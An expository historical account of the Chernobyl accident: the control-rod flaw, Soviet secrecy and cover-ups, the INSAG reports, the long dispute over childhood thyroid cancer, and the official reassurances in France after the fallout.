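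The control rods made this worse. Each had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it, which kept water out of the channel when the operators raised the absorber. The graphite was about 4.5 metres long in a core 7 metres high, though popular accounts call the rods "graphite-tipped". When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction in the lower part of the core could speed up before the absorber had gone far enough to stop it. Engineers call an emergency shutdown a scram, and they call this effect a positive scram.

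An operator pressed the emergency button at 1:23:40, though nobody has established why. The control rods moved at about 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took roughly three seconds to replace the water at the bottom. The alarms for rapidly rising power came at 1:23:43.

The danger depended on the margin, the equivalent number of rods already in the core. Shteynberg's commission cited calculations that a shutdown with a margin of about 30 rods would slow the reaction strongly, while a margin of 15 would remove less than one β of reactivity in the first six seconds. With a margin of 7, a shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds. That night the power had fallen very low, and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. To keep the reactor running, the staff had raised nearly all the rods. A calculation after the accident put their margin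 at 8.

The rules set a minimum of 15 rods, so the staff had broken them. But the manuals treated the margin as a way to keep the power evenly spread through the core, and did not explain that the emergency system depended on it. The computer equipment that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result. Bryukhanov was defending himself when he told the Politburo in July that he had not known why there was a limit of 15 rods, but the manuals support his claim.

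### Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975, a fuel channel burst in the first RBMK, at Leningrad, and released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. Shteynberg's commission found this unconvincing, because in May 1976 specialists from the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the RBMK's design, had discussed the effect of steam on the chain reaction and the need for faster emergency shutdown. They evidently understood that the design was at fault, but the people running other RBMK plants did not learn the real cause. Bryukhanov said in July 1986 that "we did not know" something similar had happened at Leningrad.

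Engineers discovered the positive scram effect in late 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl. That December the Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific adviser, warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown could add reactivity, and that a fuller analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The institute proposed redesigning the control rods and, until then, limiting how many operators could fully raise.

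In February 1984, the chief designer's organisation told all the RBMK plants that it intended to limit the number of control rods fully raised at once to 150, with the rest kept at least half a metre inside the core. Nobody put this limit into the operating rules. It would have given weak protection, since it would still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods. According to the IAEA, many of those responsible believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never arise.

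The two warnings failed for different reasons. After Leningrad, officials gave the plants a false or at least very incomplete account of the cause, which is an information restriction. After Ignalina, the designers told the plants that a change was coming but did not follow through, which looks more like negligence than concealment. Either way, the operators on duty in 1986 had no explanation of the danger. Lyman (2026), in *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons*, lists several causes of the accident and puts "excessive secrecy" above them all. Leningrad supports that view better than Ignalina, because by 1984 the people who could have changed the rods knew about the fault and still did not change them.

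### What the leaders heard in July

Specialists inside the Soviet Union suspected the control rods almost at once. On 1 May, V. P. Volkov, who led a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the core's design, not the operators' actions, had caused the accident. He wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. Later that month, energy ministry experts also named the rods among several causes. But in June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a scientific council that, according to Shteynberg's commission, reduced the causes to staff errors.

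The energy ministry ran the plant, so it stood to gain if the design was at fault, while the Ministry of Medium Machine Building stood to gain if the operators were. Aleksandrov's institute had advised on the reactor. The Soviet Union had no body outside both camps to judge the dispute. These competing interests are a good reason to want one, though they do not settle who was right.

On 3 July, Shcherbina told the Politburo that the staff's mistakes were the key cause and that serious design flaws had turned them into a catastrophe. He described the effect of steam, which was twice as strong as the designers had projected, and said the control rods could increase it as they began to enter the core. He also warned that foreign inspectors would "ostracize" the RBMK.

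Alexander Meshkov, the first deputy minister of Medium Machine Building, insisted that the reactor was safe if the staff followed the rules. Gorbachev accused him of defending professional pride and putting all the blame on the operators. Meshkov's minister, Yefim Slavsky, called the accident "a hand-made explosion" and the RBMK a good, durable reactor. Valery Legasov of the Kurchatov Institute said that the reactor fell short of Soviet and international standards but was not a bad machine. He added that specialists had known its weak spot for 15 years and that he was personally to blame too.

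The public did not hear this argument. Later in July the Politburo issued a statement announcing Bryukhanov's expulsion from the party and criminal proceedings against the people responsible. A newspaper reported the statement under the headline *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*.

### One secrecy list in two copies

In July 1986, offices across the Soviet government received a list of 26 kinds of information about Chernobyl to keep secret. *Inventory of Information Subject to Classification on Issues related to the Accident* (1986), from the Wilson Center, an American research institute, is a translation of the KGB's copy, which is stamped 8 July. The Wilson Center's *List of Information Subject to Classification concerning Questions Associated with the Accident* (1986) comes from the hydrometeorological archive in Ukraine and is stamped 28 July. Both have the same items and reference number,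 so they are copies of one list.

| Information | Grade |
|---|---|
| The true reasons for the accident | Secret |
| The amount and composition of the release | Secret |
| Radiation maps, and results for a whole province, republic or the country | Secret |
| Single measurements of soil, water and the like | Official use |
| Summaries of food, feed and land above permitted limits | Secret |
| Summaries of people's doses and radiation sickness | Secret |
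| Full details of the damage to the plant | Official use |
| Technical plans for closing off the wrecked reactor | Official use, until a decision to publish |
| Building costs, pay and numbers of workers | Secret |

"Official use" was a lower grade of restriction that let officials circulate a document at work but not publish it. The list mentions open publication only for the engineering plans and repairs, and gives no reasons for its grades.

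Some items on the list were probably kept secret for military reasons, since new ways to clean up contamination or treat radiation sickness had military uses. It is much harder to find a military reason for hiding which foods were over the limit. The different grades for single readings and summaries suggest that officials mainly wanted to prevent anyone from seeing the whole pattern. A farmer could learn little from one soil measurement but could use a map to decide whether to move the cows. The first item is also hard to explain innocently, because officials who believed that the published cause was complete would not have needed to keep a "true" one secret.

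### The Stasi and KGB files

Cassidy's April 2026 article in The New Daily draws on three years of research in the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Most KGB files are in Moscow and closed to researchers, but a 1991 German law opened many Stasi files, including the Stasi's exchanges with the KGB. Both services kept detailed records of radiation, hospital cases, crops and livestock, and only the most senior officials saw them. According to the Stasi files, the public was to be told there was "absolutely no danger".

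Many East Germans could pick up Western television, so they knew their government was not telling them the truth. They also distrusted the Western stations and were unsure what to believe. Children refused milk at school, and shoppers asked whether vegetables had grown in a greenhouse. To dispose of the unsold food, the Stasi favoured exporting more of it to West Germany, arguing that spreading it among more people would keep anyone from eating an unsafe amount.

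The Soviet government did much the same with meat. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and later a member of the Soviet parliament, quotes a secret document of August 1986 in the National Security Archive collection that recommended distributing contaminated meat as widely as possible and mixing one part with ten parts of clean meat. Another instruction, which Cassidy quotes, excluded Moscow. Mixing lowers the dose to each person but leaves the total amount of radioactivity in the food unchanged, and people who do not know about the mixing cannot choose to eat something else.

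Ukraine's security service released other KGB files in April 2021. As Rappler reported, they show that officials covered up a release at Chernobyl in 1982, and that Moscow learned in 1983 that the plant was one of the country's most dangerous. In 1987 the KGB secretly replaced a French journalist's soil and water samples from near the plant with fake ones. The service published its statement about the files for an anniversary, and its government had reasons to emphasise Soviet deceit, but Shcherbina's report to the Politburo supports at least the account of the 1982 accident. If the file on the samples is accurate, swapping them was worse than withholding a document, because it would have given the journalist a false measurement that looked independent.

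### Vienna

The Soviet government offered information to the IAEA's director general during his visit to Moscow on 9 May, and on 21 May the IAEA's board decided to call a meeting of experts, which took place from 25 to 29 August. Legasov led a delegation of 28 specialists, and Physics Today's *Soviets assess cause of Chernobyl accident* (1986) called their report "very frank". A delegate from the UKAEA, the authority that had run Windscale, wrote that the 400 or so experts had gained a satisfactory working knowledge of the accident.

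The foreign experts had good reason to be impressed by the Soviet delegation, which gave a detailed chronology, explained the effect of steam, and supplied data on rod positions and power distribution just before the explosion. It also discussed how much radioactive material had escaped, a subject that had been on the secrecy list a month earlier. Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* shows that the admission of some design flaws was public before the meeting opened. But the Soviet report gave the prime cause as an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff, and did not mention the positive scram.

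Legasov left out the rods even though he had heard Shcherbina describe them on 3 July. The published minutes contain no order to omit them, but the omission can be explained without one, since the scientific council had already settled on staff errors and the "true reasons" were an official secret. Soviet scientists also had some real uncertainty about the cause. The Kurchatov Institute had considered 13 possible explanations, and it approved its own study, which concluded that only the rods could explain the data, only after the Vienna meeting. In August, Soviet scientists could fairly have said that they were unsure how much the rods had contributed, but they should still have disclosed a known fault in the emergency shutdown system.

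Foreign analysts still identified the control rods' effect, using the data from Vienna. With the power concentrated at the top and bottom of the core, the effect of steam seemed too small to account for the surge that the Soviet delegation had described, so some analysts looked for another source of reactivity and proposed the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at another Vienna conference, in 1987. As with the ecology papers from the Urals, outsiders had worked out what a partial release left out, this time within about a year.

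### From INSAG-1 to INSAG-7

Within weeks of the August meeting, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, worked with the Soviet experts to prepare an "agreed report" on it. The IAEA published this as the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. INSAG's members found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to develop alternatives, but they warned that it would be surprising if a report written so quickly proved correct in every detail.

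INSAG-7 revised it six years later.

| Point | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) | What changed the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown | Too slow | Also able to raise the power, and probably a decisive factor | Foreign calculations, Soviet admission in 1987, reports on Ignalina |
| Too few rods in the core | A violation | A violation, and far more dangerous than INSAG had realised | The rod fault |
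| Running below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No such rule existed | The actual operating rules |
| Switching off emergency cooling | A violation | Permitted with the chief engineer's approval, and irrelevant to the explosion | The rules and the test plan |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | It would have saved the reactor | Required at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner | The rules and the rod fault |
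| The fall in power before the test | Operator error | Possibly a fault in the control system | Soviet commission and the manager of the test |

The staff had blocked a signal that would have triggered a shutdown when the turbine valves closed, 36 seconds before the operator pressed the shutdown button. The signal would have inserted the same control rods into a core in much the same condition, so leaving it active might not have prevented the accident. In 1986, however, blocking it looked like the mistake that had caused the accident.

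The mistake about 700 megawatts came from Soviet experts, who told INSAG in the week after the meeting that the rules had forbidden prolonged operation below that level. Shcherbina had told the Politburo on 3 July that such a rule was "now" in place, meaning since the accident. The experts may have confused the new rule with the old ones, or they may have misled INSAG on purpose. The Soviet side did not hand over the operating manual, so INSAG could not check the rules that the operators had supposedly broken. With the manual, it could have caught this error and some of the others in 1986.

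INSAG-7 still faulted the staff, who had planned the test for at least 700 megawatts, could not get the power back above 200, and changed the procedure on the spot to go ahead. INSAG called some of their critical actions "most ill judged" and did not retract its first report, although it gave more weight to the design and to the weakness of Soviet regulation. Shteynberg's commission went further and said that pressing the emergency button had started the accident. INSAG thought this might never be certain but did not really matter, since the fault could have destroyed the reactor and people had known about it for years.

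Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who ran the test, thought that even INSAG-7 was too hard on the operators. He wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that it repeated an error about the cooling water temperature that he had pointed out to the IAEA in 1987. He had an obvious interest in the verdict, but INSAG had accepted his information on other points.

### What Soviet citizens could read

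Foreign delegates in Vienna learned more about the accident than most Soviet citizens did. In November 1988, the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev to protest that officials were obstructing the publication of *The Chernobyl Notebook*, by the nuclear engineer Grigori Medvedev. According to Savranskaya's summary of the letter, Sakharov said it made no sense for people abroad to know more about the disaster than the people it had happened to.

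Openness would not have guaranteed trust. Swedish authorities published what they knew, and a Swedish report in Savranskaya's collection found that the public was not always satisfied, because the figures changed and the units were confusing. But scientists could check and correct the estimates that Swedes doubted. In 1991 Shteynberg's commission wrote that no Soviet scientific organisation had yet published a full, well-founded account of the accident, and that the public remained very suspicious of RBMK reactors. Many people saw no difference between new promises that the reactors were safe and the old ones.

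In December 1991, in the last weeks of the Soviet Union, Yaroshinskaya saw workers loading parliament's archives into cars and decided to copy the secret records of the Politburo's Chernobyl group before they disappeared. An official told her to ask permission from the organisation that had classified them, the Communist Party, which had already been banned. She photocopied them at the newspaper *Izvestia* and put the originals back in her office safe. Then, thinking about what might happen if the Communists returned to power, she took out the original of the first record and left the copy in its place.

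## Chernobyl's health data and the dispute over thyroid cancer

The records that Yaroshinskaya copied in 1991 include counts of hospital patients from the first weeks after the accident. Soviet officials kept most medical data on Chernobyl secret until 1989. Soon after they relaxed the rules, doctors in Belarus and Ukraine reported a sharp rise in thyroid cancer among children, but many foreign specialists thought the rise had come too early for the accident to be the cause. The doctors were right, but the main international bodies took about six years to agree.

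### What the hospitals recorded

*Chernobyl's Dirty Secrets* (Yaroshinskaya, 2011) quotes secret minutes of 12 May 1986, which record that 10,198 people had entered hospital for examination and treatment and that 345 of them had symptoms of radiation sickness. Officials wrote the minutes for one another and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so the minutes are good evidence of what the hospitals had reported. They are weaker evidence of how many people were ill, because the total includes people admitted only for examination. *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* (Baverstock and Williams, 2006), by two specialists in radiation and cancer, gives a later figure of about 150 patients treated for acute radiation sickness, of whom 28 soon died. Many of the rest of the 345 may have had something else. Radiation sickness begins with nausea and vomiting, which fear or an infection can also cause,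 and a doctor with no dose reading may have to follow the patient's blood counts for weeks to tell the difference.

Yaroshinskaya suspects a trick behind the discharge of most of the patients. She connects it with a decision in the minutes of 8 May, when the health ministry approved limits on public exposure ten times higher than before, and up to fifty times higher in special cases. The government did set special limits. The IAEA's *The International Chernobyl Project* (1991), the overview of a later international assessment, lists 100 millisieverts for the first year, 30 for 1987 and 25 for 1988. But the connection with the discharges is her own inference. Doctors diagnose radiation sickness from symptoms and blood tests, not from these limits, which officials use to decide when to move people or ban food. It is also reasonable to set separate limits after an accident, since the ordinary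 ones are meant for exposures that governments can plan. The secrecy is harder to defend, because it kept people from objecting to the change.

The government adopted a lifetime limit of 350 millisieverts, above which people would have to move. L. A. Buldakov, who helped develop the limit, told a conference in Vienna in 1991 that a short exposure below 1,000 millisieverts had no noticeable effects, and that his group had divided this figure by about three to allow for children, according to the IAEA's proceedings, also called *The International Chernobyl Project* (1991). That is a weak basis for a limit meant to prevent cancer, which takes years to appear. The Belarusian Academy of Sciences rejected the limit in April 1989, and that October the Soviet government asked the IAEA to assess it.

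The most serious claim about diagnoses comes from a KGB district office in Kyiv. It reported that the regional hospital and at least one other were writing "vegetovascular dystonia" in the notes of patients with signs of radiation sickness, citing instructions from the Ukrainian health ministry. Soviet doctors used this term for complaints such as dizziness, palpitations and tiredness with no clear physical cause. Euromaidan Press (2021) published the passage in translation. It is fairly good evidence, because the report was internal and named the regional hospital's head physician, A. Klimenko, who warned that the practice would confuse treatment and later claims for disability and pensions. But the ministry's instruction is missing, and the translator left out some words just after the mention of it. The instruction would be defensible if it told doctors to use the term until they had a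 dose or a blood result. If it applied to patients whose signs were already clear, as the KGB's wording suggests, it amounted to falsifying their records.

Doctors also had trouble making the diagnosis. In October 1986, a group of clean-up workers in a sanatorium complained to the party that no doctor familiar with radiation sickness was checking them, according to a letter in the National Security Archive collection. Even in 1991, Ukraine had precise doses for only 56,000 of its 129,000 clean-up workers. A tired, dizzy man with no recorded dose might have been suffering from radiation, overwork or fear, and his medical notes aren't enough to determine which.

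### 1,356 people in thirteen settlements

Physics Today's *International Team Examines Health in Zones Contaminated by Chernobyl* (1991) described the Soviet government as having a "credibility gap" on health by 1989. At the government's request, the IAEA set up the International Chernobyl Project, in which some 200 volunteer experts from 25 countries had about a year to check the Soviet findings. Itsuzo Shigematsu, who ran the Hiroshima institute that studies survivors of the atomic bombs, chaired the committee responsible for the project's conclusions.

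The project covered about 825,000 people who still lived on contaminated land, and left out evacuees and clean-up workers. Fred Mettler, the American doctor who led the health team, later explained in an IAEA bulletin that by 1990 nobody could reduce the clean-up workers' doses, while people on the land were still receiving radiation. Leaving out the two groups was sensible for a study meant to help decide who should move, but it made thyroid cancer harder to find because the evacuated children had received the highest average doses.

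Mettler's team compared seven contaminated settlements with six similar ones outside the contaminated area. In each, it chose people by year of birth to examine about 20 at each of five ages (2, 5, 10, 40 and 60), for a total of 1,356 people. The doctors checked thyroids, blood, growth and general health. They found plenty of illness, but about as much in the clean settlements as in the contaminated ones, and 10 to 15 per cent of adults in both needed medical care. The committee concluded that it had found "no health disorders that could be attributed directly to radiation exposure", though anxiety about radiation was severe. In the contaminated settlements, 72 per cent of adults wanted to move away.

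The examinations could reveal almost nothing about thyroid cancer, which normally affects about one child in a million each year. The team examined nearly 800 children, perhaps half of them on contaminated land. Even if the rate there had already risen to 80 per million, the figure Belarusian doctors later reported, 400 children would have produced only about 0.03 cases a year, and the team would have needed about thirty such surveys to expect a single case.

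The only useful evidence was therefore in hospital records and cancer registers. The committee thought the registers were too poor to show whether thyroid cancer had increased, and wrote that "only hearsay information relating to such tumours was available". It did expect that the thyroid doses reported for children might produce a detectable increase later.

### The objections in Vienna

Scientists discussed the draft report in Vienna in May 1991. According to the proceedings, the chairman of Belarus's Chernobyl committee objected to the word "hearsay". He said the Gomel region had registered 14 thyroid cancers in 1990, compared with one in all the years up to 1985. An institute in Minsk had checked the diagnoses and Moscow had confirmed them. He asked the IAEA to change the passage before publication, warning that it would undermine confidence in the project.

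N. D. Tron'ko, who directed the Institute of Endocrinology in Kyiv, reported that his clinic had operated on 20 cases of thyroid cancer in 1990, up from one or two a year from 1985 to 1988. He said that in theory no extra cases should have appeared yet, because the delay between exposure and cancer had been ten years in Hiroshima and Nagasaki and eight in the Marshall Islands, which received fallout from American bomb tests. He thought that better medical care might explain the rise, but so might a shorter delay, and more than 8,000 children in Ukraine had received high radiation doses to the thyroid.

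Mettler replied that pathologists at his own institute had confirmed 20 cases since the project finished, presumably Tron'ko's. He accepted that tumours could appear after five years, but said there was no reliable earlier rate for comparison and that doctors might have switched from feeling children's necks to using ultrasound. He expected the answer to take another five or ten years.

Abel Gonzalez of the IAEA doubted that any study could detect late effects. He said that people on contaminated land had received doses about a hundred times lower than the Japanese atomic bomb survivors, so a study with the same power would need ten thousand times as many people. His arithmetic was correct, because random variation falls only with the square root of the number studied. But his figures were for whole-body doses, and children's thyroids had received far more. Mettler told him that there might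 be groups of children in whom thyroid cancer would be "very easy to see".

### The letters of 1992

Most Western scientists first heard about the rise in thyroid cancer from two letters in *Nature* in September 1992. Vasily Kazakov of the Belarusian health ministry and his colleagues wrote one, and a group that included Baverstock, then at the WHO, and Williams wrote the other. The Independent reported that Belarus had seen an average of four cases a year from 1986 to 1989, and that the rate had since reached 80 per million children. India Environment Portal's *Sudden jump in infant cancer cases* reported that the number in Gomel rose from one or two a year to 38 in 1991. Down To Earth's *Causing cancer* (1992) reported that a WHO team that went to investigate found 102 cases in Belarus.

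Other scientists, including Shigematsu, soon wrote to *Nature* about the letters, and Ron, Lubin and Schneider continued the exchange in *Thyroid cancer incidence* (1992). The doubts at the time were about whether the tumours were really cancer, whether screening had merely found more of them, and whether iodine-131 could cause cancer so soon, or at all. Swedish doctors had followed large numbers of patients given iodine-131 for tests or treatment and had found no significant increase in thyroid cancer.

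Each of these doubts had some basis. Soviet laboratories had old equipment, and the Ukrainian health minister reported that doctors had tested children's thyroids at least two or three times in 1986 alone. *Chernobyl-related cancer*, a later dissenting paper, still attributes much of the rise to screening, poor microscope slides and patients from elsewhere whom hospitals wrongly registered as Chernobyl cases.

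### How researchers settled it

Pathologists could check the diagnoses fairly quickly. Specialists in Belarus and Cambridge examined 134 of the Belarusian cancers together and agreed on 98 per cent of them, according to the IAEA.

Baverstock and Williams explained the Swedish results in their 2006 article. Almost none of the patients were children, and later work on X-rays showed that the risk is much higher for people exposed when very young. The expected delay was also a poor guide because it came from much smaller groups, in which the first tumours might easily take longer to appear. Among millions of children with a normal rate of one in a million, a few early cases were enough to stand out.

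Screening was the hardest objection to answer, because it did increase the number of cases diagnosed. But screening alone did not explain the pattern of cases. *Children become the first victims of fallout* reports that about half of the new Belarusian cases were in Gomel, where the iodine fallout had been heavy. The rise came in 1990, four years after doctors started checking thyroids, though the early checks were probably less sensitive. Children born after 1986, who were not exposed to the iodine, showed no increase.

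By 1993, Belarus had recorded 233 cases of thyroid cancer in four years, according to the editorial *Thyroid cancer and the Chernobyl accident*. A thyroid report in the IAEA's bulletin in 1996 described the evidence that radioactive iodine was the cause as circumstantial but "very strong", and reported that no other plausible explanation had been found. Baverstock and Williams considered the final proof to be a 2005 study that compared the doses of young people with thyroid cancer to those of similar people without it.

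Long-term studies have since addressed the effect of screening more directly. UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of Data on Thyroid Cancer in Regions Affected by the Chernobyl Accident* (2018) reviews one that followed 12,514 Ukrainians who had been children or teenagers in 1986 and whose doses were estimated from direct thyroid measurements made that year. Everyone had the same series of examinations, so screening should have raised the number of cancers found about equally at every dose. Instead, the cancer rate rose with dose, by 1.91 times the background rate for each gray, with an uncertainty range of 0.43 to 6.34 that excludes zero. In a similar Belarusian group, the relation with dose also held for the 48 cancers that doctors had found before the screening began.

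### Twenty thousand cases, about a quarter from radiation

UNSCEAR's latest count is close to 20,000 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015 in Belarus, Ukraine and the four most contaminated regions of Russia, among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident. UNSCEAR attributes about a quarter of these cases, some 5,000, to radiation. The uncertainty range extends at least from 7 to 50 per cent, or 1,400 to 10,000 cases. Japan's Ministry of the Environment still gave the figure as a quarter in March 2024.

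This share is much lower than the early studies suggested, but it is compatible with their results. If radiation adds *R* times the background rate, its share of all cases is *R*/(1 + *R*). In the Ukrainian study, *R* is 1.91 times the dose in grays.

| Group | Excess, *R* | Share due to radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the worst-hit parts of Belarus, by 1995 | about 200 | 99.5% |
| The Ukrainian study group, average dose 0.65 gray | 1.24 | 55% |
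| Children in contaminated areas who were not evacuated, average dose 0.17 gray | 0.32 | 25% |

The last row is only a rough check, since UNSCEAR's count also includes less contaminated areas, but it matches UNSCEAR's figure. The share of cases due to the accident has also fallen as the exposed children have grown up, because thyroid cancer is much more common in adults and ultrasound finds more of it. When the count was about 7,000, Mettler told VOA that most of the cases were due to the accident. He may have slightly overstated the share, since one estimate for the years up to 2001 put it at 60 per cent in Belarus but 30 per cent in Ukraine.

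The share of thyroid cancers attributed to radiation also depended heavily on age at the time of the accident. In a Russian study, researchers attributed to radiation about 60 per cent of the cancers in people who were under five in 1986, but less than 3 per cent in those who were 10 to 17. Treatment usually works, and UNSCEAR knew of 15 deaths among the first 6,848 patients.

### What slowed recognition

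Secrecy delayed the recognition of thyroid cancer less than one might expect. According to AAUP's *The Big Secret in the Academy Is That Most Research Is Secret*, an essay by the historian Kate Brown, the restrictions on Chernobyl health data lasted until June 1989 and the cancers began to increase the following year, so there was no earlier thyroid epidemic to hide. The secrecy still did harm. It kept Soviet doctors away from foreign specialists and their journals, and it left few people believing official figures of any kind by 1990.

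The missing dose records were a greater obstacle to proving that radiation caused the cancers than to noticing the increase. Doctors can see that a clinic has operated on 20 children instead of one or two without knowing the children's doses. Brown writes that the KGB treated the measurements of radioactivity in patients' bodies as Soviet property and refused to share them with the visitors, and that someone stole four computers containing dose data during the summer of 1990. Better access would probably have let researchers relate cancers to doses years earlier. But the project had seen enough estimates of thyroid doses to predict an increase, so it had reason to examine the first reports of one closely.

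Prior expectations seem to have been the main obstacle, because people with no stake in nuclear power shared them. Tron'ko, whose patients had the cancers, said that in theory such cancers should not exist yet. J. Nauman, a Polish delegate who thought the report too reassuring, wanted it to say that radiation effects of this kind should not be expected before 1995. Even Baverstock, who believed the Belarusian doctors, called the disease's early appearance unexpected.

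The influence of institutional interests is harder to measure. Baverstock and Williams recall that senior IAEA officials were hostile to the reports for several years, and think the agency's duty to promote nuclear energy made such news unwelcome. They had signed one of the 1992 letters and so were involved in the dispute, but they also blame the WHO, where Baverstock had worked, for rivalry and a badly run programme. They also cite the US National Cancer Institute, which by 1992 had completed a study showing that earlier estimates of iodine doses from the Nevada bomb tests were much too low, but did not publish the results until after a newspaper leak in 1997. The same division ran the institute's Chernobyl research, so its officials would have had a motive to doubt that iodine-131 was dangerous, though this doesn't show that they acted on it.

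The best evidence that interest or pride played a part is that the IAEA did not correct its report. By May 1991, when the technical report was still an unedited draft, Mettler knew that 20 of the cancers were real. According to his 1996 article, the published version still stated that the data were inadequate to show whether thyroid cancer had increased. This was statistically defensible, but readers needed to know about the 20 confirmed cases. In the article, Mettler defended the project by pointing out that it had predicted extra thyroid cancers, but did not mention those cases.

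### Kate Brown's account

Brown, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks thyroid cancer was only the part of the damage officials could no longer deny. Soviet Ukraine sent thousands of doctors and nurses, who examined 70,000 children and more than 100,000 adults in the first summer. Their classified reports showed yearly increases in five major categories of disease. In April 1989, the radiobiologist Evgeny Konoplya reported to Moscow from Belarus that birth defects, heart disease, anaemia and other illnesses had risen, and Moscow kept his findings secret. Brown argues that Western specialists dismissed this work because they relied on studies of Japanese atomic bomb survivors, who had received one brief external dose, and because many of them worked for nuclear agencies that faced lawsuits over bomb tests and weapons plants.

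Her account of the Soviet side is consistent with the secrecy lists of 1986, and she is right that the project's report did not adequately cover the children's cancers. Some of her other charges conflict with the record. She writes that the visiting scientists verified the cancers and then called them anecdotal, but Mettler told the conference that the confirmation came after the project had ended. She also says that the report blamed people's ill health on "radiophobia", a word the committee expressly rejected because it considered their fears serious and not irrational. She argues that scientists with security clearances knew of thyroid cancer in 79 per cent of exposed Marshall Islands children but could not mention it because the studies were still classified in 1991. However, Tron'ko, a Soviet doctor, openly discussed the islanders' thyroid cancers in Vienna that year. Her figure also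 seems far too high unless it includes benign growths.

The wider rise in illness is much harder to judge than the cancers, and several Soviet scientists doubted the evidence for it. A. K. Gus'kova, a Moscow specialist in radiation sickness, told the Vienna conference that many of the inconsistent findings came from badly organised Soviet studies, while findings from the well-run studies broadly agreed with the project's. P. V. Ramzaev reported that recorded birth defects had increased fivefold in the affected part of Russia. But the most contaminated district had fewer than a clean one, and he found that some local health services recorded every case while others made little effort to. If better recording caused the increase, the classified reports could give a false impression even if they were written honestly.

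Brown answers some of this in her essay. Many doctors had left the contaminated areas, so hospitals there were probably missing illness rather than overdiagnosing it. She also argues that contaminated food reached the settlements the project treated as clean. Belarusian scientists had found nearly as much radioactivity in the bodies of people from the lightly contaminated Vitebsk region as in those of people from the south. This is a good objection to any study that groups people by how contaminated their local soil is, and if she is right, the project could have missed a real difference. Showing that radiation caused the illnesses would still require a link with measured doses, like the one for thyroid cancer.

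Baverstock and Williams take a position between Brown and the IAEA. They see no sign of a major increase in serious birth defects and no reliable increase in leukaemia, but they object that "no increase has been observed" often means that nobody has done an adequate study. They also criticise a 2005 press release in which UN agencies said that up to 4,000 people could eventually die, less than half the number readers could calculate from the report itself. Other estimates of eventual cancer deaths across Europe range from about 16,000 to 60,000, depending mainly on the total dose and the risk researchers assume.

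Brown blames the project for the lack of a large study of low doses. In September 1991, four months after the Vienna conference, a UN appeal for Chernobyl raised less than $6 million of its $347 million target. Brown reports that the main donors cited the project's findings "as a factor". The findings may well have been one, but the Soviet Union was also collapsing that month, which gave governments other reasons to hesitate.

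## France and Cumbria after Chernobyl: official reassurance and public trust

Chernobyl's fallout also reached countries where reporters could question ministers and outside scientists could take their own readings. In early May 1986, officials in France and Britain told the public that they were safe. Both governments published measurements, but many people concluded that officials had lied. The French still joke that the cloud "stopped at the border", a claim they often wrongly attribute to the head of the radiation protection service. In Cumbria, hill farmers lost faith in government scientists after a three-week ban on moving sheep led to controls that lasted 26 years.

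### What Pellerin told the French

France's radiation protection service, the SCPRI, measured radioactivity in air, food and soil. The government left communication to its head, Professor Pierre Pellerin, a doctor, according to a history by ASN, the nuclear safety authority. Schmitt, in *Le nuage de Tchernobyl*, defends Pellerin and says that the public received regular information from 29 April, when the cloud appeared. The news site Enerzine quotes Pellerin's communiqué of 2 May, which called preventive iodine tablets neither justified nor timely and said that radioactivity would have to rise ten thousand or a hundred thousand times more to cause significant public health problems. Pellerin therefore acknowledged an increase but played it down. British ministers gave the same advice about tablets four days later.

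On 6 May the Agriculture Ministry went further, announcing in a communiqué that France had been "totally spared" by the fallout because of its distance from Chernobyl (Belbéoch and Belbéoch, *Tchernobyl une catastrophe*, 1993). This was false. Schmitt objects that critics never quote the communiqué's second sentence, which mentioned increases in radioactivity, and that they blame Pellerin for the first, which was not his. But the two sentences contradicted each other, so anyone who read both would have had to guess which to believe.

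According to Energethique, high pressure over Britain protected mainland France at first, a television weather presenter said that the cloud had stopped at the border, and the journalist Noël Mamère repeated the phrase to Pellerin. *Décès du Pr Pierre Pellerin*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports that Pellerin sued people who attributed the phrase to him and won. On the accident's fortieth anniversary, the Gazette Nucléaire, a critical bulletin, still attributed the claim to "the authorities". That attribution is unfair to Pellerin, but the claim is close to what the Agriculture Ministry announced.

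The Belbéochs make a better criticism of Pellerin himself when they write that the SCPRI described the situation as normal in its daily bulletins, and after a few days as normal again, without ever having described it as abnormal. Aurengo (2006), a professor of nuclear medicine, explained in an interview that the service had to judge the risk almost in real time, before anyone could map the fallout on the ground. That is a good reason to publish a provisional judgement and to label it as provisional.

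### German limits and a French laboratory

Enerzine contrasts Pellerin's reassurances with the precautions health authorities elsewhere in Europe took over fresh milk, fruit and vegetables. In West Germany, the radiation protection commission set a limit of 500 becquerels of iodine-131 per litre of milk, while the state of Hesse allowed only 20.

Germany's stricter rules do not show that French officials were hiding a danger. The two German limits differed by a factor of 25, so they can hardly both have marked the level at which milk became harmful. Fallout in France also decreased from east to west, so a precaution that made sense in Alsace might have been pointless in Brittany. But officials could have advised parents in the east to give small children powdered milk for a few weeks, which would have cost little and prevented much of the dose from iodine. It would have been hard for them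 to give this advice while insisting that everything was normal.

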